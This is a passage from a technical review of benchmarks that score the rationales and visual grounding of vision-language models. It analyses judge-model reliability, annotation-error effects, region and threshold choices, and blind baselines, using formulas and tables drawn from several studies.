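| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
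| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

These are small models from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. On MMVP before correction, OpenVLThinker had the most unsupported steps and the most right answers, while MM-Eureka had the fewest of both. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a low rate of unsupported steps evidently doesn't guarantee good answers.

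Because the rate divides by all perception steps, a model could also lower it without making fewer errors, by opening every chain with a few obvious truths ("The image shows a chart"). The rate also gives a wrong background color the same weight as a misread number that the answer depends on.

The improvement after correction should be read with some caution because one Claude model made the corrections and another scored the results. When Uppaal and colleagues compared methods for detecting unsupported steps, they treated Claude Sonnet 4's labels as correct. Claude 3.7 matched those labels with an F1 score of 97.8% for unsupported steps. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the bad steps and raises few false alarms. Both models agreed much less closely with people, so the lower rates after correction may partly reflect errors that the two models share.

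Answer accuracy is a check that doesn't depend on Claude's grades, and it improved in five of the six rows. However, when a large Qwen model replaced Claude 3.7 as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's accuracy on MMVP dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%, even though its rate of unsupported steps, as counted by Claude Sonnet 4, still fell to 2.1%.

### When a whole explanation counts as right

To assign an explanation to one of the four outcomes (RR, RW, WR or WW), researchers must combine the grades for its claims into a single verdict. The rule they choose greatly affects the result.

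Under a strict rule, an explanation fails if any of its claims is unsupported. Dahiya and Saini, in *Beyond Answer Correctness*, apply this rule to questions about charts, looking for correct answers that come with at least one claim the chart doesn't support. On 200 questions from the ChartQA-Pro test, a vision-language model answered almost every question correctly, but 87.1% of its correct answers came with unsupported claims. After they trained the model in stages, first for competence with charts and then for supported explanations, that share fell to 35.7%.

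Under this rule, long explanations fail more often. If each claim has a probability e of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the share of explanations with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − e)^n

for n claims. With an error rate of 10%, this is 88% for explanations with 20 claims and 41% for those with five. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement that Dahiya and Saini report just by writing less. Their training may well have made the claims more accurate, as they intended, but the share of faulty explanations can't distinguish accuracy from brevity. A rate per claim, reported alongside it, could.

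The same formula links the strict rule to Uppaal and colleagues' rates. The chains that people annotated had about 3.3 perception steps on average. If 13.4% of steps are unsupported, as for ThinkLite-VL on MMEvalPro, about 38% of chains of that length would contain at least one unsupported step. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same chains. Still, a model that seems fairly reliable per step can seem rather unreliable per explanation.

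#### Valid rationales for wrong answers

Lee and colleagues use a more lenient rule, counting a rationale as valid if it passes two checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checks whether the image reasonably supports the central claims of the whole rationale, ignoring minor imprecision. GPT-5, using only the text, checks whether the rationale supports the model's answer.

The study trained four small models on rationales written by larger models, then tested them on about 206 picture-message pairs. It repeated the training and testing five times with different data splits. The four outcomes below are percentages of all cases, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

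| Trained model | RR | RW | WR | WW | Wrong answers with a valid rationale | Accuracy | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.5 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 4.9 | 80.9% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 51.9 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 80.5% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.9 | 12.4 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 74.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% |

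Between 74% and 81% of the wrong answers had a valid rationale, about the same as for right answers (72% to 83%). IR, the accuracy among cases with a valid rationale, is therefore almost equal to the overall accuracy, so a valid rationale is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

Training improved the rationales but made them less informative in this respect. Averaged over the four models, RR rose from 32.9% to 58.9% and WW fell from 21.8% to 5.9%, but the amount by which IR exceeded accuracy fell from 3.4 points to 0.4.

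The definition of validity explains much of this. A rationale has to support the answer the model gave, so a wrong answer can still have a valid, well-grounded rationale. The larger models that wrote the training rationales were told the right answer and asked to justify it, which teaches a model to argue for a given conclusion. After training, the rationale supported the model's own answer in 99% of cases, so validity depended almost entirely on whether the rationale described the image accurately. A picture often contains true evidence for both sides. For example, a kitchen with dirty windows and cleaning supplies might encourage one viewer to clean and discourage another.

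Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible. People's ratings of persuasiveness varied so much that Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least 75% of the clear votes agreed. They also tested 246 pairs on which four annotators had split evenly. The trained Qwen model's rationales were about as well grounded on these pairs (87.2%) as on the ordinary test pairs (86.0%), so grounding did not distinguish the disputed pairs from the ordinary ones.

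Neither judge checks whether the evidence is a good reason for the conclusion. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model labeled a picture persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The claim is true and supports the answer, but people found the picture unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues call this a message-relevance shortcut, in which a model treats the presence of something related to the message as proof that the picture is persuasive. GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with people on 90% of such decisions, found the shortcut in 64.6% of the untrained Phi model's "persuasive" verdicts and 25.7% of the trained model's. In Gemma, the share rose from 1.8% to 4.4% after training.

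#### Right answers with faulty explanations

Lee and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only right answers, and these models produced some clear RW cases. One model had to decide whether a picture conveyed "Prepare for national emergencies". It described a first-aid box with a red cross as a gift box, but correctly answered that the picture was unpersuasive. In the same set of results, the image judge rejected 31 rationales, 27 of which accompanied right answers.

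Another model generated a long explanation of why a picture was persuasive, then correctly answered that it was not. Checking each claim against the picture could miss this contradiction, since every claim might be true. Detecting it requires comparing the explanation with the answer. Of 21 such contradictions, 17 came with the right answer. The reward for these models did not discourage such contradictions.

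### Where judges and people disagree

The judges in these studies are much better at reading text than at checking it against a picture. Lee and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when judging whether a rationale supports the answer, but 0.15 when judging whether the picture supports the rationale.

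Uppaal and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. Their intraclass correlation, on which 1 also means perfect agreement, was 0.93 for the number of perception steps in a chain and 0.69 for the number of unsupported ones. Agreement on unsupported steps was lowest, at 0.56, for questions from ScienceQA, a test of school science. For questions from MMMU, a test with college-level problems, they report both 0.82 and 0.70 for what seems to be the same setup. The 0.82 may be a copying error, since its row is identical to Qwen's.

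Even the 0.69 is weaker evidence than it seems. Uppaal and colleagues correlated the number of flagged steps per chain, so a judge and a person who each flagged one step would agree perfectly even if they flagged different steps. Both annotators also co-wrote the paper, so they knew the definitions well. This helps consistency, but people outside the project might disagree with them about which descriptions are loose and which are false.

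More elaborate instructions didn't always help. Having the judge describe the picture first raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.69, but asking it to justify each label as well lowered the correlation to 0.65.

#### Splitting a rationale into facts

In early tests, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 grade rationales both as a whole and by splitting them into separate facts and verifying each one. The table compares GPT-5's grades with the majority vote of three people. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of good rationales that the judge classified correctly and the share of bad ones, so a judge that approves everything gets 50%.

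| GPT-5's method | Balanced accuracy | F1 for good rationales | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rationale | 57.1% | 91.3% | 0.15 |
| Separate facts | 65.3% | 60.6% | 0.10 |
| Separate facts, with a tuned pass mark | 55.6% | 91.9% | 0.13 |

When the judge graded each rationale as a whole, it accepted most of the bad ones. When it verified the individual facts, it caught more of the bad rationales but also rejected many that people accepted. According to Lee and colleagues, this happened especially when a rationale interpreted a mood or a symbol. When some unverified facts were allowed, the judge accepted the good rationales again but missed most of the bad ones. None of the three methods is good enough to rely on, and in this field at least, splitting a rationale into facts brought no clear benefit.

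Lee and colleagues chose to improve the judge that reads the whole rationale. The judge had accepted, for example, "security personnel" for people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. They wrote stricter guidelines, added five worked examples and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra, which raised balanced accuracy to 80.1% and kappa to 0.42. Because they made all three changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the newer model. Splitting the rationale might also work better with GPT-6 Astra than it did with GPT-5.

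#### Errors on new rationales

The new guidelines came from studying the old judge's mistakes, so a fresh sample is a fairer test. Lee and colleagues collected 300 more rationales, again with three human votes each:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

The judge wrongly accepted 31% of the rationales that people rejected and wrongly rejected 12% of those that people accepted. The paper describes the judge as conservative because 33 of the 42 disagreements were wrongful rejections, but people accepted 271 of the 300 rationales, so the judge had far more opportunities for that kind of error.

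Lee and colleagues also point out that people agreed with 96.4% of the judge's acceptances, and suggest using the judge to screen for grounded rationales. But 90.3% of the rationales were acceptable before any screening. Screening would reduce the share of bad ones from 9.7% to 3.6%, but it would discard 33 good rationales to remove 20 bad ones.

All these estimates are uncertain because bad rationales are scarce. In a further test, Lee and colleagues chose 100 rationales that relied equally often on literal content, emotion, symbolism and composition. People confirmed that 96 of them cited evidence that was in the picture. The judge's balanced accuracy was 79.2%, but the other four rationales carry half the weight in that figure, so a different verdict on one of them would change it by 12.5 points.

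## How annotation errors change the score

Judge models and wrong references both introduce error into a rationale score. When a reference is wrong, a model gets no credit for giving the right reason and gets credit for making the same mistake as the reference. The effect on the score depends on how many references are wrong and whether models make the same mistakes.

### Random errors

Let t be a model's true rationale accuracy, e the share of references that are wrong, and c the chance that a wrong rationale matches a wrong reference. Suppose also that the errors have nothing to do with which pictures the model finds hard. A right rationale then matches only if the reference is right too, which happens in a share t(1 − e) of cases. A wrong rationale can match only a wrong reference, which adds (1 − t)ec:

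measured accuracy = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)ec

In the human check of the "doubly right" data, participants judged 13.8% of the annotations wrong, so e = 0.138. Because the list has thousands of reasons, two errors rarely coincide and c is close to zero, so the formula reduces to 0.862 × t. A perfect model scores 86.2%, and two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 69.0% and 60.3%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks by 14%, from 10 points to 8.6. If each model is tested on its own random sample, a researcher needs about 65% more pictures to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

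With yes-or-no references, such as whether a bird has black wings, c is 1, because two wrong answers to the same question always agree. At the same error rate, a perfect model still scores 86.2%, but a model that is always wrong scores 13.8%, so gaps between models' scores shrink by 28%.

If e and c are known, the formula can also be used to estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy. The untrained CLIP model had a measured rationale accuracy of 49.6% on CIFAR-10+, and dividing by 0.862 gives a true accuracy of 57.6%. Setting c to 7.9%, the chance that five random picks from that dataset's 63 reasons include a given one, lowers the estimate only to 57.0%. Uncertainty about e matters more, because sampling error in the human check alone means a perfect model could score anywhere from about 81% to 91%.

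Random errors affect the four outcomes unequally. The table applies e = 0.138 and c = 0 to the invented model from the first section, assuming that every error is in the rationale and none in the category.

| | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 40 | 34.5 |
| RW | 30 | 35.5 |
| WR | 10 | 8.6 |
| WW | 20 | 21.4 |
| PT | 57% | 49% |
| IR | 80% | 80% |

PT falls by the same 14% as rationale accuracy. IR doesn't change, because RR and WR shrink in the same proportion.

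The extra RW ("right for the wrong reason") cases are false alarms, in which the model's answer and rationale were both right and the reference was wrong. Here they make up 16% of measured RW, but the share grows as models improve. If a model's true PT is 95%, its measured PT is 82%, and 72% of its measured RW cases are annotation errors. Most of the RW cases collected to repair a good model would therefore be annotation errors.

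### Errors that a model can learn

The formula fails when a model has trained on references with the same errors as the test. Mao and colleagues took their training and test pictures from the same searches, so any systematic error appears in both. For example, GPT-3 listed rice as a feature of sashimi, and a search for sashimi with rice is likely to return sushi. A model that trains on those pictures can learn to call sushi "sashimi" and give the rice as its reason, which will raise its score on the test.

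An example that Mao and colleagues present as a success may show how annotation errors change the score. Untrained CLIP labels a picture as sushi. After training, the model labels the same picture as sashimi because the dish is "typically made with white rice, fish, and vegetables".

To allow for learned errors, let g be the model's accuracy on correctly annotated pictures and q the share of wrong references that it reproduces:

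measured accuracy = g(1 − e) + qe

Random annotation errors shrink the differences between models' scores, but errors that a model has learned can change which model scores higher. A perfect model has g = 1 and q = 0, and scores 86.2% as before. A model with g = 0.9 that has learned every error scores 0.776 + 0.138 = 91.4%, although its true accuracy is 77.6%.

A score above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign. One example is the bird models that matched the cleaned attribute labels 97% of the time, against 82% for the workers' own labels. Below that level, learned errors are harder to spot. It isn't known how many errors in the "doubly right" data follow a pattern a model could learn. The human check found about 28 wrong annotations among its 200 pictures, too few for a reliable estimate of q. Correcting the annotations of a few hundred test pictures by hand, then scoring the same models against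 both the original and corrected annotations, would give a better estimate.

Patterned errors also arise when researchers reuse labels for a new purpose. In visual entailment, a model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The original dataset for the task was built from labelled pairs of sentences by replacing the first sentence of each pair with the photograph it described and keeping the label. If a caption mentions only a man on a bench, "The man wears a hat" is labelled "neutral". The photograph usually shows whether he wears one, so that label is usually wrong for the picture. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) corrected labels of this kind before adding written explanations to the data, and called the result e-SNLI-VE.

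The formula also assumes that a wrong rationale never matches a right reference, which may not hold for written explanations. The assumption is reasonable when rationales come from a fixed list, but not when they are scored by textual similarity. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) compared a model's explanations with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. After training on the task, the model scored 89.16%. The scores were very similar without the training, and also when black images replaced the pictures. An explanation written without seeing the picture can't be well founded, except by luck, so a high score on this measure is almost no evidence that an explanation is right. Correcting the references would not help, because the fault is in how the texts are compared.

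### One listed reason out of several

A reference can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a picture shows three valid reasons for its category, and the reference lists one. A model that names one of the three at random has a true rationale accuracy of 100% but scores 33%. In general, if a picture shows v valid reasons and the reference lists l of them, such a model scores l/v.

The 13.8% doesn't include this problem, because the participants did not report missing reasons. Lee and colleagues see the same difficulty in visual persuasion, where it is hard to set a consistent standard because several rationales can be valid for one image and message.

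Mao and colleagues reduce the penalty by accepting the recorded reason anywhere in the model's top five. A model that ranks all three valid reasons in its top five gets full credit whichever one the reference lists. But the recorded reason comes from the search query used to find the picture. When several valid reasons could fill the five places, the benchmark partly tests whether a model can guess the query.

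Incomplete references also affect training. The why prompt's training raises the similarity between a picture and its recorded reason relative to the other pairings in the batch. If one picture's recorded reason is "crest" and another's is "blue plumage", training pushes the first picture away from "blue plumage", even when blue plumage is clearly visible in it.

#### Giving partial credit

Rasekh and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the references in their 2025 paper. With about three recorded reasons per picture, the rationale is no longer simply right or wrong. Its accuracy is the share of the recorded reasons that the model finds:

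rationale accuracy = correct rationales / recorded rationales

If the category is right, the share of the model's reasons that match the reference counts towards RR and the rest counts towards RW. If the category is wrong, the two shares count towards WR and WW instead. For example, the reference for a castle might list a moat, towers and stone walls. A model that answers "castle" and gives the moat, the towers and a drawbridge as its reasons gets 2/3 for RR and 1/3 for RW. The model gives as many reasons as the reference contains, so it can't raise its score by listing more.

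The table compares the two papers' results for the why prompt. In both papers, the model was trained on pictures that each had one recorded reason. The last four columns are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | RR, one reason | RR, several | Category right, one | Category right, several | PT, one | PT, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 36.9% | 89.1% | 97.6% | 79.5% | 37.9% |
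| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.0% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 33.3% | 20.4% |
| Food101 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 77.1% | 86.1% | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Caltech101 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 76.1% | 88.6% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SUN | 6.7% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 58.1% | 44.7% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.6% | 2.9% | 25.3% | 59.9% | 14.3% | 4.9% |

RR fell by almost half on CIFAR-10 but nearly doubled on SUN. PT fell on all six datasets, so RR rose on SUN only because the model named the right scene almost four times as often as in the original paper.

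It would be a mistake to conclude that the single-reason test had overrated the why prompt's rationales on CIFAR-10 and underrated them on SUN, because several other things changed between the two papers:

- **Scoring.** Suppose a model ranks a picture's three valid reasons first, fourth and fifth. It gets full credit under the old rule, whichever reason is on record, but only a third under the new one, which looks at its top three.
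- **Pictures and reasons.** The new CIFAR-10 collection has 1,773 pictures, down from 2,201. SUN lost 28% of its pictures and 22% of its reasons, and a shorter list is easier to match.
- **Model.** Rasekh and colleagues used the "large" CLIP model for every dataset except ImageNet, while Mao and colleagues may have used the "huge" one.
- **Training.** Mao and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, of 40 for most datasets. Rasekh and colleagues report 0.004.

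The changes in scoring and references could plausibly explain the lower PT, but they don't obviously explain why the same method recognised 58% of scenes rather than 15%. A controlled comparison would score the same output from one trained model by both rules, using only the pictures that are in both collections.

#### Training on several reasons

Rasekh and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, which needs no training. It takes the vectors of the image and the chosen reasons, finds the subspace they span, and projects each category's vector onto it. It then compares the projection with the average direction of the image and the reasons. However, that direction already lies in the subspace, so the projection has no effect on the result. The score for category c is simply proportional to

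c · x + c · r₁ + c · r₂ + …

where x is the image's vector and r₁, r₂ and so on are those of the reasons. All terms after the first compare one text with another and don't involve the picture. This favours reasons that sound like the category, which suits a test whose references come from a language model's list for that category.

The next table shows RR on the new benchmark before and after training on its multiple reasons. Before this training, the why prompt had been trained on single reasons, and the new method had not been trained at all.

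| Dataset | Why prompt, before | Why prompt, after | New method, before | New method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.94% | 20.61% | 41.18% | 58.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.99% | 9.45% | 22.56% | 28.48% |
| Food101 | 15.21% | 8.10% | 22.15% | 26.26% |
| Caltech101 | 19.81% | 11.94% | 23.00% | 28.80% |
| SUN | 11.96% | 5.82% | 12.84% | 15.73% |
| ImageNet | 2.92% | 4.75% | 8.35% | 12.61% |

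The why prompt scored worse on five of the six datasets when the references were more complete, and ECOR showed the same pattern. Rasekh and colleagues explain that these methods treat each reason separately and can't model several reasons for one picture together.

The new method leads in RR, but RR doesn't reflect its lower accuracy in naming categories. Without training, it named the right category less often than the why prompt on every dataset except CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was right for 29.2% of pictures, compared with 59.9% for the why prompt.

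Part of its gain from training could also come from learning errors in the references. The object detector added most of the references for both the training and test pictures, and its error rate is unknown. If 30% of its additions were false, about a quarter of all references would be wrong, and a perfect model would score about 75%. A model trained on the detector's output could score higher by repeating the detector's mistakes. The additions make the references more complete but may also make them less accurate, and RR can't separate the two effects.

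### Boxes, masks and the cut-off

References for image regions can be too loose. Wang and colleagues used exact masks where a dataset had them and rectangular boxes elsewhere. These are the results for one CLIP model before fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Reference region | PT |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | Box | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | Box | 89.4% |
| Caltech-101 | Mask | 73.4% |
| CUB (birds) | Mask | 30.6% |

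The other three models follow the same pattern. Across all four, the lowest PT with boxes is 87.1% and the highest with masks is 76.3%.

A box always contains the object plus some background, so the share of a heat map that falls inside it (the RMA) can only be equal or higher. Suppose a bird covers 15% of a picture and fills half of its box, and the map is four times as strong on the bird as elsewhere. With the mask, the RMA is

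(0.15 × 4) / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85) = 41%

The box adds another 15% of the picture at the lower strength, which raises the RMA to 52%. The same map now passes the 50% threshold, although the model has not changed.

It is unclear how much of the 64-point gap between dogs and birds comes from the boxes. The birds may be smaller in their pictures than the dogs or have more distracting surroundings, or CLIP may really rely more on the background for birds. Like CUB, Caltech-101 uses masks, yet its PT is 43 points higher, so the type of region can't be the only cause.

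The published figures make two other explanations for the difference between dogs and birds less likely. PT covers only correctly classified pictures, which might have been unusual in one of the datasets, but rationale accuracy over all pictures, calculated from accuracy, PT and IR, differs just as much, at 92% for dogs and 28% for birds. A coarse heat map could spill over the edges of a tight mask, but a CLIP version with patches half as wide did no better on birds, with a PT of 29.4%.

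A researcher could measure the effect of the boxes directly by scoring the same bird heat maps twice, once against the CUB masks and once against the smallest rectangle around each mask. This would require no new annotation. Any difference between the two scores would be due to the shape of the region alone. If a gap between birds and dogs remained when both were scored with boxes, it would need another explanation.

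Loose regions can also hide changes in a model. When attention moves from a dog to the grass between its legs, it stays inside the box. Full fine-tuning lowered this CLIP model's PT on dogs only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.2%. The model's evidence may have hardly moved, or the boxes may have been too large to show the movement.

#### Why 50%?

The threshold matters as much as the region. For an object that covers 15% of the picture, the map has to be 3.8 times as strong on the object as elsewhere to reach an RMA threshold of 40%, 5.7 times to reach 50%, and 8.5 times to reach 60%. The bird in the example above, with a factor of 4, fails at 50% with its mask but passes at 40%, so lowering the threshold lets it pass, just as using the box did.

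Wang and colleagues' example is also sensitive to the threshold. At 55%, their map of the bird's head (56.8%) would count as a correct rationale, but their map of its whole body (53.1%) would not. At 60%, both would count as wrong.

Wang and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the learning rate and the kind of fine-tuning, and tried another kind of heat map. The direction of their results stayed the same. Plotting PT against the threshold would show whether it also stays the same at thresholds other than 50%.

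A threshold on the attention map can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues report that models' attention covers less than 5% of the reference mask for actions and spatial relations, and they interpret this as reliance on a few cues instead of the whole scene. To measure coverage, they scale each map so that its highest value is 1 and keep only the pixels at 0.5 or above. If a single patch receives very strong attention, a region with 40% of that strength is dropped. The low coverage may therefore partly reflect sharp peaks in the maps, particularly as the masks for actions and relations are large. Their main measure, average precision, needs no threshold and so avoids this problem.

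### Errors shared by the reference and the model

In the formula for random errors, c was close to zero because two independent mistakes rarely coincide. But c can be much higher if the reference and the model's rationale come from similar processes. Suppose 25% of references are wrong and a model's true accuracy is 40%. With c = 0, the model scores 30%. If its wrong rationales match wrong references 60% of the time (c = 0.6), it scores 39%. Gaps between models also shrink by 40% instead of 25%.

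VIGOR carries this risk because some of its masks come from model attention, which its main test also measures. To propose a mask for a concept, the researchers gave three vision-language models a short text that mentioned it, averaged the attention from the concept's word to the image across all layers, and kept the pixels that received the most attention. The test averages a model's attention in the same way.

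Colors and edges are the most exposed to annotation errors because they depend most on these proposals. For colors, Chen and colleagues also changed the text given to the proposal tools from "red" to "red object", so that the tools would find objects of that color. The resulting mask may cover the whole of a red-and-white bus. If a tested model's attention for "red" also spreads over the whole bus, it will match the mask even though neither isolates the red parts.

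If shared errors raise scores, colors and edges should score unusually well when the test uses attention to draw the map, and less well when it uses another method. Chen and colleagues report results for three methods: attention, Grad-CAM, and LogitLens, which estimates from the model's internal state at each patch how strongly that patch suggests the concept's word. The table counts the models whose average precision was higher for colors and edges than for objects and parts.

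| Method | Models tested | Higher for colors and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 26 | 25 |
| LogitLens | 26 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 | 5 |

Shared errors would produce this result, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Attention may just locate colors better than Grad-CAM does. It also scored higher on objects, for which segmentation tools and existing datasets supplied most of the masks. For InternVL3.5-14B, the model with the highest overall precision, attention scored 36.9 on objects and Grad-CAM scored 21.0. The advantage was larger on colors and edges, at 39.2 to 16.4. Colors could be scored again using only the masks that did not come from attention. If the advantage persisted, shared errors could not be the main reason for it.

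Chen and colleagues answer the charge of circularity only for the models that verified the masks, not for the attention maps used to propose them. They also say the masks don't depend on any particular model or method, so researchers can use them to score attention, gradients or future techniques. This claim is more convincing for objects that people outlined by hand than for colors whose masks began as attention maps.

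The concern also applies to Chen and colleagues' choice of attention as the main measure, because they based it on attention's agreement with these masks. The results on objects suggest that attention might have scored best anyway, but it is safer to compare methods on masks that none of them helped to produce.

### What happens when rationales are deliberately altered

The best way to measure the effect of annotation errors is to deliberately change the references and keep everything else fixed. Some of the clearest evidence comes from text. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of social media posts, one in English and one in Portuguese, in which annotators marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive.

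The annotators often chose different words. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese. Researchers therefore have to decide how to merge the annotators' choices before scoring a model. The usual method keeps the words that a majority marked. Muscato and colleagues also tried keeping every word that any annotator marked, and keeping a random sample of words. The table shows results for one training method, which pushes a model's attention towards the words in the merged rationale. "Overlap" measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's attention agrees with the human rationales.

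| Merged rationale | Accuracy, English | Overlap, English | Accuracy, Portuguese | Overlap, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 69.6% | 0.539 | 90.4% | 0.716 |
| Any annotator | 67.4% | 0.484 | 89.7% | 0.321 |
| Random sample | 65.9% | 0.557 | 90.4% | 0.373 |

In Portuguese, the merging rule changed the overlap score by more than half while accuracy stayed within a point. In English, the random sample had the highest overlap of the three, which is hard to interpret as better reasoning. In both languages, the random sample scored lowest on a second measure of agreement, which ranks the words and needs no threshold. Muscato and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, so the small differences may be noise, but the drop in Portuguese is probably too large for that.

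Research on images found a result similar to the unchanged accuracy in Portuguese. Training visual question answering models to attend to the regions that people marked as relevant had improved the models' answers. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, found that training with random regions improved the answers about as much. They concluded that the improvement came not from the content of the regions but from the extra training task, which kept the models from relying too heavily on patterns in the questions. Better answers after training on reference rationales are therefore poor evidence that those rationales are correct.

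## Why a correct rationale may not be the model's reason

Even an error-free reference records only what is true of a picture or a category. A rationale that matches it is correct, but the model may have reached its prediction some other way. It may have recognised the category first and then added a reason that usually goes with it, or it may have used an object's color when the shape was what mattered. If the rationale is a heat map, the map may not describe the model at all.

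### Reasons looked up from the label

CIFAR-10+ has 63 listed reasons for 10 categories, or 6.3 per category. Imagine a program that knows a picture's category and recites five reasons from that category's list without using the picture any further. Mao and colleagues count a rationale as correct if the recorded reason is among the top five, so over the ten categories the program covers 50 of the 63 reasons:

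50 / 63 = 79.4%

The why-prompted CLIP model had a PT of 70.82 / 89.07 = 79.5%. A model that recognised the category and then looked up the rationale for it would have scored the same.

The calculation assumes that every category has at least five reasons, that each reason has the same number of test pictures, and that no two categories share a reason. If some reasons had more pictures than others, the program could output the five most common ones and score higher. Shared reasons would lower its score, because each category's list would be longer than 6.3. Rasekh and colleagues report about seven reasons per category for these datasets in general, which would give a score of 5 / 7 = 71%.

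The same calculation gives different results for the other datasets. The look-up figures in the table depend on the same assumptions, and the program's figures in the RR column also depend on the assumption that the program takes its categories from untrained CLIP.

| Dataset | Reasons per category | PT, look-up | PT, why prompt | RR, look-up | RR, why prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 6.3 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 69.1% | 70.8% |
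| CIFAR-100+ | 5.4 | 92.6% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 22.3% |
| Food101+ | 4.3 | 100% | 32.8% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Caltech101+ | 5.1 | 97.9% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 23.6% |
| SUN+ | 5.5 | 91.5% | 44.7% | 23.1% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet+ | 5.8 | 86.1% | 14.3% | 37.3% | 3.6% |

The why-prompted model didn't memorize the lists for the five larger datasets, since it would have scored much higher if it had. The match on CIFAR-10+ may therefore be a coincidence. The table is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the model, because anyone could add a list of reasons to untrained CLIP and get ten times the why prompt's RR on ImageNet+, with reasons that depend on the picture only through the label.

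The why-prompted model's errors on CIFAR-10+ suggest that it does more than look reasons up. It gave the right rationale for 58% of the pictures it misclassified (6.32 / 10.94). The category comes from a vote among five sentences, so when the vote is wrong, at most two of the five can name the right category. Two reasons picked from that category's list without using the picture would include the recorded one only about 32% of the time, so the model must have paired the right reason with the wrong category in some pictures. It may have found the reason in the picture, but similar categories such as cats and dogs may also share reasons, and the model misclassified fewer than 50 pictures.

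A blind baseline would show how much of a score depends on the picture. It would take the category plain CLIP predicts, add the five most common reasons for that category in the training data, and be scored the same way as the model. Only the part of the model's PT above this baseline would be evidence that it found its reasons in the picture. Another check is to swap the recorded reasons among test pictures of the same category and rescore the model's output. The score would fall if the model took its reasons from the picture, but would stay about the same if it looked them up by category.

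In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2, a small text-only language model, as a blind baseline to write a rationale for a given correct answer without seeing the image. They compared it with versions that also received information from the image. Three crowd workers saw the image and judged whether each rationale supported the answer. The table shows the share of positive judgments.

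| Dataset | Text only | Best version with image | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR (film scenes) | 53.1% | 60.9% | 87.2% |
| e-SNLI-VE (visual entailment) | 46.8% | 47.5% | 78.7% |
| VQA-E (questions about photographs) | 47.2% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

On VCR, the blind model's rationales passed more than half the time, and image information added only eight points. On e-SNLI-VE, the gain was tiny because image information helped when the picture contradicted the sentence (from 46.9% to as much as 61.0%) but hurt when the picture supported it. Marasović and colleagues suspect that the data caused the drop. People wrote those explanations for a caption that the model never receives, so an explanation may depend on a word like "jumping" that nobody could predict from the picture.

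People did catch some of the rationales written without the picture. When workers judged the VCR rationales without seeing the picture, they passed 70.6% of those from the text-only model. The pass rate was over 17 points lower when they could see it. GPT-2 is far behind current models, which would do better both with the picture and without it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the general reason why a correct rationale may not be the model's own. If a separate text generator learns from human explanations how to explain a model's decisions, it is trained to give plausible explanations, which doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to how the model made those decisions.

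### Descriptions that do no work

Menon and Vondrick's classifier may not rely on the descriptions, even though its prediction is an average over them. Each description comes in a sentence that also contains the category's name, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and the name alone may determine the prediction.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". They called the result WaffleCLIP. These are average accuracies over eight datasets for one version of CLIP:

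| Text added to the category's name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the category | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same few GPT-3 descriptions, drawn at random, for every category | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another category | 55.03% |

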